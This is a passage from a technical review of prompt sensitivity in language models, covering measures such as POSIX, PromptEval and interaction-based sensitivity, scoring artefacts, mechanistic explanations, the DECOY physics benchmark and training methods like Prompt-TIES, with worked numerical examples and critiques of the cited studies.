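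Chance could account for much of this pattern. If no template were better than any other, but any two disagreed on a random 10% of questions, the standard deviation of accuracy in a subject with 246 questions would be √(0.1/(2 × 246)), or 1.4 points. The expected range over 100 templates would then be about 7 points in that subject and about 1 point over all 14,000 questions. So a 10-point range in one subject doesn't show that some templates are much better than others.

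For numerical predictions, a question-by-question measure should compare the predictions rather than their errors, which were the same size for every alloy in the previous section's example.

### Changes in likelihood

Accuracy also ignores a switch from one wrong answer to another, and any change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. POSIX, an index by Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, captures both. It uses *N* prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with the same meaning, and the model's response $y_j$ to each. It then measures how much the probability of each response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it:

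$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\ln\big(P(y_j\mid x_i)\,/\,P(y_j\mid x_j)\big)\big|}{L_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the number of tokens in response $y_j$. The index for a dataset is the average of ψ over its questions.

Suppose a model answers 176.4 to one wording of the falling-ball prompt and 178.2 to a second. It assigns 176.4 a probability of 0.10 under the first wording and 0.02 under the second. It assigns 178.2 a probability of 0.01 under the first wording and 0.08 under the second. The log ratios are ln 5 = 1.61 and ln 8 = 2.08. Dividing each by the answer's length of five tokens and averaging gives ψ = 0.37 nats per token.

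On MMLU without examples, changing the template gave Llama-2-7B a sensitivity index of 1.12, which means the probability per token typically changed by a factor of three. Spelling errors gave an index of only 0.08. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive, but adding even one example to the prompt almost always reduced the index.

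POSIX can be computed without knowing the correct answer, but it requires the probabilities of responses the model didn't choose, which developers of closed models often withhold. Like the token loss used in training, it doesn't account for how far apart two numbers are, so for regression it can supplement a comparison of predictions but not replace it.

### Estimating the spread from few evaluations

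Running 100 templates on all of MMLU takes 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues introduced, estimates the distribution of accuracies from a small fraction of them. It uses a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on how well the template works, $\theta_i$, and how hard the question is, $\beta_j$:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

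The method chooses which template-question pairs to run. At each step it picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then a question with the fewest. It then fits the parameters to the results by logistic regression and fills in each missing answer with its predicted probability. A template's estimated accuracy is the average of its real and filled-in answers.

This corrects for luck in the choice of questions. If a model answers nine of ten easy questions correctly with a template, the template's raw average is 90%, but the filled-in answers to the harder questions lower the estimate. Polo and colleagues also tried versions that predict $\theta_i$ from features of the template's text, so that results from one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

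On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated accuracy quantiles across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. The median describes typical performance, and the 5% quantile describes what a user who writes poor prompts might get. Extreme quantiles like this usually needed more evaluations than the median. The simple model assumes that a template makes every question easier or every question harder, so it can estimate the spread of accuracies but can't show which individual answers change.

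Running the templates is hard to avoid because it is difficult to tell in advance which wordings will work. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each and tried to predict which versions a model would answer correctly. On trivia questions, a trained text classifier was right about 66% of the time. Llama 3.1, asked to make the same predictions itself, predicted success for nearly every version and was right less than half the time.

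### Variation between prompts and between runs

Since a model can give different numbers for an identical prompt, the researcher has to run each prompt several times to find out how much of the variation comes from the prompts. If *y* is the prediction and *p* the prompt, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_p\big(E[y\mid p]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{E_p\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid p)\big]}_{\text{between runs}}$$

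Suppose four wordings of the falling-ball prompt, with three runs each, produce these distances in metres:

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 174 | 176 | 178 | 176 | 4 |
| B | 170 | 172 | 174 | 172 | 4 |
| C | 179 | 180 | 181 | 180 | 1 |
| D | 165 | 168 | 171 | 168 | 9 |

The average variance between runs is (4 + 4 + 1 + 9)/4 = 4.5. The four means have a variance of 80/3 = 26.7, but some of this is run noise, because each mean averages only three runs. Subtracting 4.5/3 = 1.5 leaves 25.2 for the variation between prompts. The total variance is 25.2 + 4.5 = 29.7, and the choice of prompt accounts for 85% of it.

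Twelve runs give a more precise average if each uses a different prompt. Averaging 12 runs of a single prompt leaves a variance of 25.2 + 4.5/12 = 25.6, or a standard deviation of about 5 metres, because repetition does not reduce the effect of the prompt. Averaging one run each of 12 different prompts leaves a variance of 29.7/12 = 2.5, or a standard deviation of about 1.6 metres. Neither approach removes an error that all the prompts share, and here the overall mean of 174 metres is 2.4 metres too low.

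Four prompts are enough to illustrate the method but not to measure sensitivity well. If the prompts' means follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation between prompts runs from about 3 to 19 metres. A study with only one run per prompt cannot separate prompt sensitivity from run noise.

Many studies avoid run noise by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but this can exaggerate small effects. If an edit changes the probabilities of two answers from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the output switches from the first answer to the second. PSS could count this as a full disagreement, while the log ratio in POSIX would be only 0.04.

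### The case that scoring creates the sensitivity

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Earlier studies often scored multiple-choice questions by likelihood. They counted the permitted answer that the model gave the highest probability as its choice, without letting the model write anything. This method can misjudge a model that would have begun with "The answer is", or would have written "B" where the template expects "2". Hua and colleagues instead let the models write their answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also given the question, then judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

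For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, likelihood scoring gave accuracies between 0.25 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the average accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, since 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03.) Guessing among four options would get 0.25, so with the worst template, likelihood scoring put the model at chance level even though it could answer 90% of the questions.

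The rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, for the four open models on the first three benchmarks and for all seven models on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

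On MATH, the conventional scoring used a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions, and its scores were already as stable across prompts as the language model judge's. This suggests that the quality of the scoring matters more than whether a language model does it.

In the multiple-choice comparison, the models wrote an answer only in the judged condition, so some of the improvement may come from letting them write rather than from the judge's tolerance. Judges can be sensitive to prompts too. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 differently worded instructions for judging four models' responses, the ranking of the models changed in 36% of cases. Their judge had to assess the quality of open-ended responses, which is harder than comparing an answer with a known correct one, as Hua and colleagues' judge did. Replacing Hua and colleagues' judge with GPT-4o-mini barely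 changed the ARC-Challenge results.

### How much sensitivity remains

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, the answers to 86% of the questions were either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. The figure was 68% on MATH and only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The choice of template therefore affected whether Gemma-2 was right on almost half of the GPQA questions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness.

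But agreement among all 12 templates is a strict standard, so the 52% understates how often two templates agree. When even one template differs from the rest, at least 11 of the 66 pairs disagree. The 48% of questions without full agreement therefore imply a PSS of at least 0.48 × 11/66 = 0.08. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. Its value of 0.67 for GPQA implies a PSS of at most 0.16. Two randomly chosen templates would thus disagree on between 8% and 16% of the questions. The study used greedy decoding, so some of these disagreements may be between answers the model found almost equally likely.

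The argument about scoring applies even less to numerical predictions. A judge can rightly accept "Sudan's capital" for "Khartoum", but not 142 metres for 176.4 metres. Scoring can still go wrong if software misreads a unit or a number in scientific notation, and a pass mark such as "within 5%" can turn a tiny change in the prediction into a failure. Neither problem is likely to explain the 82% change in error in the previous section, because the model had to reply with only a number and the measure was the average size of the error.

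### Separators and answer order

Later experiments found large effects from very small edits. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the examples in a prompt, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". The standard deviation of its scores across all the separators was only 8.8 points, so the 46-point range comes mostly from one or a few very bad separators.

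Using a larger model didn't eliminate the sensitivity. On a test of common sense, scores varied by 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and by 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Naming the separator in the prompt consistently helped, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14 points.

It is unclear how much of this effect would remain under more tolerant scoring. A score of 33% is close to guessing, which could mean that GPT-4o gave wrong answers or that the software failed to recognize correct ones. Some of the effect probably arises inside the models, because good separators increased the models' attention to the relevant parts of the examples in a lookup task. For numerical data, some separators are relevant to the task, since a hyphen before a number can look like a minus sign.

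*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary et al., 2026) compared factual questions with belief-style questions, which ask about opinions and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Consistency, the share of a question's prompt variants that produced the most common answer, averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief-style ones. Paraphrasing had little effect on factual questions (consistency 0.938). Changing the order of the answer options had by far the largest effect (consistency 0.485 for factual questions and 0.328 for belief-style ones).

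The figure of 0.485 may be partly a scoring artefact. If the researchers compared the content of the chosen options, average consistency could not be lower than average accuracy, because the correct answers alone would produce that much agreement. The models would then have answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly after shuffling. Weak models might score that low, but Hua and colleagues' four small open models answered 83% to 90% of ARC-Challenge correctly. The scoring may instead have compared letters, in which case a model that always picked the same option would seem inconsistent whenever that option's letter changed. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original ones, but are less explicit about shuffled options.

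### Consistency in the strongest models

The models in these studies are mostly small or old, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest available in November 2026. Its 544 questions are easy for people and form 136 families of four, each an original and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the logic. These changes test more than prompt sensitivity, since changing the objects can change the correct answer.

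The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the exam's main measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries, or 16 times in total. The same five models averaged 86% by this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 19%.

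Part of the drop occurs because a model passes a family only if all 16 answers are right. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The actual rate of 86% means that errors cluster, with the best models getting every answer right in most families and failing repeatedly on a few. Averaging more runs would help little with such errors. The 86% also combines variation between runs with variation between questions, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

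The exam doesn't show how often strong models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. People are not perfectly consistent on these questions either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 91% on a single attempt.

Reading images was the main difficulty and accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The exam has 316 questions with images and 228 with only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). These figures imply that the models' failure rate on text questions was at most about half their rate on image questions. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on images. This is encouraging for numerical prediction from text, although the exam was not designed to test few-shot prediction.

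## Why does irrelevant wording change the output?

Language models learn to predict text, which does not by itself make them treat two phrasings of a task alike. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They argued that models are trained on language, not ideas, so a model may handle the same idea differently when the words change.

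In one test, both models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. They were more accurate when the prompt first mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, a hint that could reasonably help, as real variable names do. They were also more accurate when the prompt merely began "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information. In another test, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written as digits, but only 17% when they were written as words in alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD".

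Sensitivity to wording can make a model better at predicting text. On a web page, "tWo HuNdReD" probably signals a joke, so a correct calculation is less likely to follow. But where wording makes no difference to what follows, a model predicts better by ignoring it, so training also rewards insensitivity. The training objective explains why models don't automatically ignore irrelevant wording, but it doesn't predict which edits will change the output or by how much. Developers later train models to follow instructions, a step McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis.

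### A bound on the change in log-probability

In a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the vector of the prompt's final token determines the probabilities for the next token. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu used such vectors to derive an upper bound on how much rewording a prompt can change the output.

Suppose two phrasings produce the vectors $h_0$ and $h_1$, and let $f(h)$ be the log-probability of a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option. If the vectors are close together, a first-order (straight-line) approximation describes the change in $f$:

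$$f(h_1)-f(h_0)=\nabla f(h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)+\text{remainder}$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ lists how quickly $f$ changes as each number in the vector changes. The remainder shrinks with the square of the distance between the vectors, so Liu and Chu drop it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives

$$|f(h_1)-f(h_0)|\lesssim\|\nabla f(h_0)\|\,\|h_1-h_0\|$$

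The two phrasings should therefore receive similar probabilities if the model represents them almost identically, or if its output barely responds to the difference.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to four billion weights, using 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between phrasings grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. In ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained for comparison, images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. They concluded that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them as a classifier would, and that this makes sensitivity hard to avoid.

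The comparison with the classifier is weak. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do the same for the language model. Vectors in a transformer usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two phrasings can grow even if the angle between their vectors stays the same.

The output may also change little even when the upper bound is high. For example, if the gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and rewording shifts the vector by (4, 3), their lengths are 0.5 and 5, so the bound is 2.5 nats. But the first-order change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, because the shift is perpendicular to the gradient.

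The first-order argument can also fail in the other direction, because the remainder may be large when the vectors are far apart. For example, if $f(h)=-h^2$ and $h_0=0$, the gradient and the supposed bound are both zero, yet moving $h$ to 2 changes $f$ by 4. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors, and there is little reason to trust it at a distance of 70.

They also tried an intervention, which is better evidence than the bound. They ran one phrasing through a model, replaced its vector partway through the layers with the vector from another phrasing, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability between phrasings on school science questions was 2.49 nats without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through, 1.06 halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters. But copying part of one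 prompt's internal state into another was almost certain to make the outputs more alike. Copying every token's vector would have made the outputs identical, so the remaining 0.73 nats must come from the vectors they didn't replace.

The way the templates end may be a simpler explanation for some of the original 2.49 nats. Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. Without "Answer:", a model is less likely to continue immediately with a letter, even if it would choose the same option. Hua and colleagues described this scoring problem.

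How far an edit moves the vectors may also be a poor guide to how much the edit matters. Typing errors usually moved them furthest, followed by spacing or punctuation slips, then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. Yet when Chatterjee and colleagues measured changes in likelihood on open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect in most models. The studies used different models and different paraphrases, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Within each model family, models with a larger average bound did have a higher PromptSensiScore, but each family included only two or three models.

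### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the word combinations responsible for a changed answer. They hid words in a question and recorded *v*, the log-odds of the correct next token, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An interaction is what a set of words contributes to *v* beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets.

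Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose *v* is −2.0 with both words hidden, −1.5 with only "green" visible, −1.8 with only "hand" visible, and 1.0 with both visible. (These values are invented.) "Green" alone adds 0.5 and "hand" alone adds 0.2, so the interaction of the pair is 1.0 − (−2.0) − 0.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. For any set of words *S*, the general formula is

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

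where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible.

The interactions always add up to the model's score. This is true for any function of the words, so it isn't evidence that the model computes its answer this way. A more informative result is that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions alone reproduced the scores closely.

To measure sensitivity, Qin and colleagues scaled the interactions and compared those from two versions of a prompt, $I_S$ and $I'_S$. Their metric, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), is the average of

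$$\frac{|I_S-I'_S|}{\tfrac12\left(|I_S|+|I'_S|\right)}$$

over all interactions that are more than about a tenth as large as the largest one in either version. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction changes sign. One question asked which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS" in the template, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which counts as 2, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

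The researchers applied the metric to 50 open models, using five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, since an interaction that kept its sign would have to shrink to 22% of its size to produce that score. Even when a model gave the same answer with two templates, most of its important interactions changed sign, more than doubled, or fell by more than half.

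Almost all models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive to prompt wording than their base versions, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. This difference remained when the models used similar numbers of weights per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that it arises because a small edit can send tokens through different sub-networks. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually helped most.

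POSIX and PromptSensiScore, which compare only outputs, also showed a benefit from examples, but POSIX showed no reliable benefit from model size. The benefit of examples may not carry over to regression, because examples in a multiple-choice prompt mainly show what kind of answer to give, while in regression they are also the data. GPT-4o-mini was still sensitive to a renaming in a regression prompt with ten examples.

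Qin and colleagues propose a common mechanism for the four factors. All four mainly stabilized interactions between a few words, while interactions between many words were the least stable and improved little. Arithmetic could partly explain this pattern, because an interaction between *k* words combines 2*ᵏ* scores. If a new template shifts each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation *s*, the interaction shifts by an amount with standard deviation 2*ᵏ*ᐟ²*s*, which is 2*s* for two words and 16*s* for eight. Interactions between many words would then look unstable even if the model processed long combinations as reliably as short ones, and a moderate reduction in *s* would do little to stabilize them.

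The method describes changes inside a model in more detail than comparing answers can. But it doesn't explain why capitalizing "ANSWERS" would change how a model combines "NOT" with "lay eggs".

### Physics problems with provably irrelevant details

Rewording a problem can change the task, which makes it hard to tell whether a different answer is the model's error. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) avoids this problem with DECOY, a benchmark of 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions that differ in one detail. A computer algebra program proves that the detail can't affect the answer, usually by checking that its symbol is absent from the formula.

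In one family of prompts, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. Each prompt also includes an irrelevant detail, the area of the laboratory floor, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36.0 J all four times, but it was less confident in that answer when the area was 80 m² than when it was 10 m². The log-probability was 1.03 nats lower, a 2.8-fold drop in probability.

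Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer falls by at least 0.5 nats between the first version and any other version. By this definition, 50.0% of 140 families were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only 25 families were sensitive for both models, compared with the 16 expected by chance, so sensitivity depends on the model at least as much as on the problem. For Qwen, the rate was 34% when the irrelevant detail was an unrelated quantity and 53% when it had the same units as the answer.

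The largest effects of such same-unit distractors came when the number was close to the answer. In one family, the correct torque is 6.928 N·m, and the prompt also gives the torque of a separate, mechanically isolated system:

| Irrelevant torque (N·m) | Qwen's written answer (N·m) | Log-probability of 6.928 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 13.86 | −45.5 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.6 |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.0 |
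| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.5 |

The log-probability fell by 10 nats when the prompt contained 6.9. In another family, the answer was 18 newtons, and the largest drop came when the prompt mentioned a wall temperature of 18 °C. This suggests that the model reacted to the numeral rather than the physical quantity. But the evidence for this pattern comes from a few near-matches. Across 100 families, the correlation between the size of the drop and how close the number in the prompt was to the answer was only 0.07.

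The torque table also shows that lower confidence in the correct answer doesn't always mean a worse prediction. Qwen's written answer was closest to the truth in the version where the log-probability of the correct answer was lowest. All four log-probabilities are extremely low (−45.5 nats is a probability of about 2 in 10²⁰), probably in part because of the format. Qwen began its replies with "Answer:" and wrote the unit as "N.m", whereas the researchers scored the string "6.928 N*m" directly after the prompt. The irrelevant number did change the log-probabilities, but those changes may be a poor guide to how often Qwen would change its answer.

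DECOY's results matter for few-shot regression because the example outputs fill the prompt with numbers in the same units as the answer. Unlike the second torque, these numbers are relevant, but a model biased toward nearby numerals could give some of them too much weight. Mishra and colleagues did not test this.

### Predicting and removing the sensitivity

Detecting sensitivity by running every problem four times takes a lot of compute, so Mishra and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before the model writes anything, whether a family will be sensitive. The probe is a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sensitive family gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

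The probe reached 0.760 on families it had not trained on. A much simpler baseline, using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (how spread out they are), reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show that the probe is better. The probe also used the best of 28 layers, which slightly inflates its score.

Neither method would detect sensitive families reliably by itself. When Mishra and colleagues set each to wrongly flag 10% of the stable families, the entropy baseline missed 64% of the sensitive families and the probe missed 71%. Another probe, trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, reached 0.766 at predicting sensitivity, so much of the signal may just reflect how hard a problem is. However, the first probe still reached 0.738 after they removed the part that correctness explained.

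The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. In 20 strongly sensitive families with same-unit distractors, they disabled four heads in layer 16 of Qwen and measured how much of the drop in log-probability disappeared, where 1 means exactly all of it. The average was 1.87, and disabling just one of them, head 11, gave 1.85. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02. Accuracy on 40 other families went from 70.0% to 71.3%, so the intervention didn't simply break the model.

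This is strong evidence that the heads carry the distractor's effect in Qwen. But 1.87 also means the intervention overshot. It turned an average drop of 1 nat into a rise of 0.87, so the model's confidence still depended on the irrelevant number, but in the opposite direction. Mishra and colleagues also report an average of 0.97 after capping each family's value at 1, which hides the overshoot by counting it as a perfect result.

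Disabling a few heads is also not yet a general remedy. It worked on families with unrelated quantities, but mostly not on those that expressed the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW. Similar interventions had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model. Different kinds of edits may therefore affect the output through different mechanisms. The uneven attention to example positions that Liu, Yang and Adomavicius found in Llama-3-8B could be another mechanism.

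### Training a model to ignore phrasing

If ordinary training gives a model no built-in reason to ignore phrasing, developers could add one by training it on several phrasings of each task. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the phrasings partly conflict. Each produces its own gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients lost about a fifth of their size. With five phrasings and random signs, 94% of the weights would be in conflict, so the phrasings agreed much more than they would by chance.

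Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts by discarding the smallest 20% of the values in each phrasing's gradient, then picking the sign with the larger total for each weight and averaging only the values with that sign. Suppose four phrasings give a weight the values 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.4, all large enough to keep. Their plain average is 0.05. The positive values have the larger total, so Prompt-TIES averages 0.5 and 0.3 and gets 0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of by size.

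Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on shuffled phrasings. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct text. The variance measures how much a question's score changes between phrasings, averaged over questions the model can solve with at least one phrasing.

| Model | Score, ordinary | Score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, ordinary | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
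|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% and 55% in the two small models, but also lowered their scores by 2.2 and 0.7 points. The large models gained little or nothing, and Qwen3-8B lost almost five points. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Only the large models used LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effect of model size. Prompt-TIES also needs more memory because it stores a separate gradient for every phrasing.

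Lower variance doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. After Prompt-TIES, Llama-3.2-1B gave the same answer to every phrasing of four out of six questions that had been especially unstable, but one of those four answers was wrong. The gap between the best and worst phrasing on a whole dataset hardly changed.

The gain from Prompt-TIES also depended on how answers were scored. When Llama-3.2-1B only had to rank a list of possible answers, its variance was 0.165 with ordinary training and 0.151 with Prompt-TIES. Both Llama models varied more when ranking than when writing, which doesn't fit well with Sadrieh's argument that ranking hides sensitivity that appears when a model writes freely. Prompt-TIES may have made the written answers more consistent without much stabilizing which option the model gave the highest probability.

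If Liu and Chu are right that sensitivity arises because a model represents phrasings too far apart, training it to bring them together should help. Sadrieh trained the two small models to give phrasings of the same question similar vectors at the end of the prompt, and different questions dissimilar ones. The vectors changed as intended. But compared with a version that aligned the vectors at the end of the answer, the variance was the same or slightly worse, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 4.4 points lower.

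## What happens when the prompt describes the expected shape of the data?

Developers shouldn't train a model to ignore every change of wording, because some changes carry information. If a prompt adds that the data follow a bell-shaped curve, the predictions should change, since that rules out other curves. Lei and Cooper studied this by keeping a few examples fixed and varying what the prompt told the model about the function behind them. They tested models ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4, all of which had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

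### How many curves fit two points?

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, in which *y* is 0.5 at both *x* = −1 and *x* = 1. Lei and Cooper define the consistent set as all the functions in a family $\mathcal F$ that pass through every example:

$$\mathcal H=\{f\in\mathcal F: f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every example } i\}$$

The width of this set at a query *x* is the largest gap there between any two of its members:

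$$W(x)=\sup_{f,g\in\mathcal H}|f(x)-g(x)|$$

If the family is straight lines, only one line fits, so the width is zero everywhere. If it is quadratics, 0.5 + *a*(*x*² − 1) fits for any *a*, and the width is unlimited everywhere except at the two examples. Bell curves are an intermediate case. The ones that fit have the form $0.5\,r^{\,1-x^2}$, where *r* is any number above 1. Here are three of them:

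| Peak height (*x* = 0) | Value at *x* = 2 | Value at *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.008 | practically 0 |

These curves differ most between the examples and hardly at all at *x* = 4. So once the family is known, a query far from the examples can be easier than one near them.

This helps to explain how a model in Lei and Cooper's extrapolation test could give sensible values for inputs up to 10,000 after seeing two points between −5 and 5. Two points fix a line, and a bell curve of ordinary width is almost zero long before 10,000, so naming the family almost fully determined the correct answers. The result still counts in the model's favour, because continuing the trend between the two points would have got the bell curves badly wrong. But the test doesn't show what happens when the curves that fit the given points diverge. Two quadratics through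 the examples above, with *a* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.02, differ by a million at *x* = 10,000.

### Correct, vague and wrong descriptions

In their prompts, Lei and Cooper described the function as unknown in type, nonlinear, or a member of a named family. Some prompts added a hint about its shape or its exact parameters, and others named the wrong family. The researchers measured the error of the predicted curve. They also fitted a line, a quadratic, a sine wave and a bell curve to the predictions, with a penalty for extra parameters, and checked whether the best fit came from the true family.

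Naming the right family improved both measures, while naming the wrong one made them worse. Further correct details made the family easier to recover. The word "nonlinear" had little effect on the fit, which is unsurprising because it rules out only straight lines. More information tended to make GPT-4o and the Qwen models more confident, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B sometimes became less confident when the prompt included a complicated formula.

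Lei and Cooper conclude that descriptions act as "effective priors", meaning that the words shift predictions systematically while the data stay the same. They do not mean that the model applies Bayes' rule. Errors caused by wrong descriptions are not necessarily a flaw in the model, since a person who trusted the description would make similar mistakes, and two or three data points may not be enough to show that the description is wrong.

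Prompt wording seems to help when it adds information about the function, but not when it tells the model to use information it already has. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues on scientific datasets, an instruction to treat the variable names as informative raised the median *R*² by only 0.014 with five examples. Also asking the model to consider causal relationships gave a gain of less than 0.001. The names couldn't replace data either, since the median *R*² with no examples was −0.335, which is worse than always answering the average.

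When the prompt doesn't describe the function, the model falls back on a default. Lei and Cooper found that predictions could follow a steady trend even with no examples. Asking a model about its default is unreliable, because in one trial the model predicted numbers along a rising line but labelled the pattern as falling. Training can change the default. After Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 models on smooth functions, the models' predictions matched smooth kernels much better.

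### How much weight should a description get?

Lei and Cooper show that descriptions change predictions, but not whether they change them by the right amount. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, used a task with a known best answer. In one prompt, they told the model that numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 60, whose mean was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. They listed 548 and 431 and asked for the next number.

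The best prediction is a weighted average. If σ is the spread of the numbers and τ is the uncertainty in the described mean *m*, the description counts as much as *c* = σ²/τ² examples. With *n* examples that average $\bar y$, the prediction should be

$$\frac{c\,m+n\,\bar y}{c+n}$$

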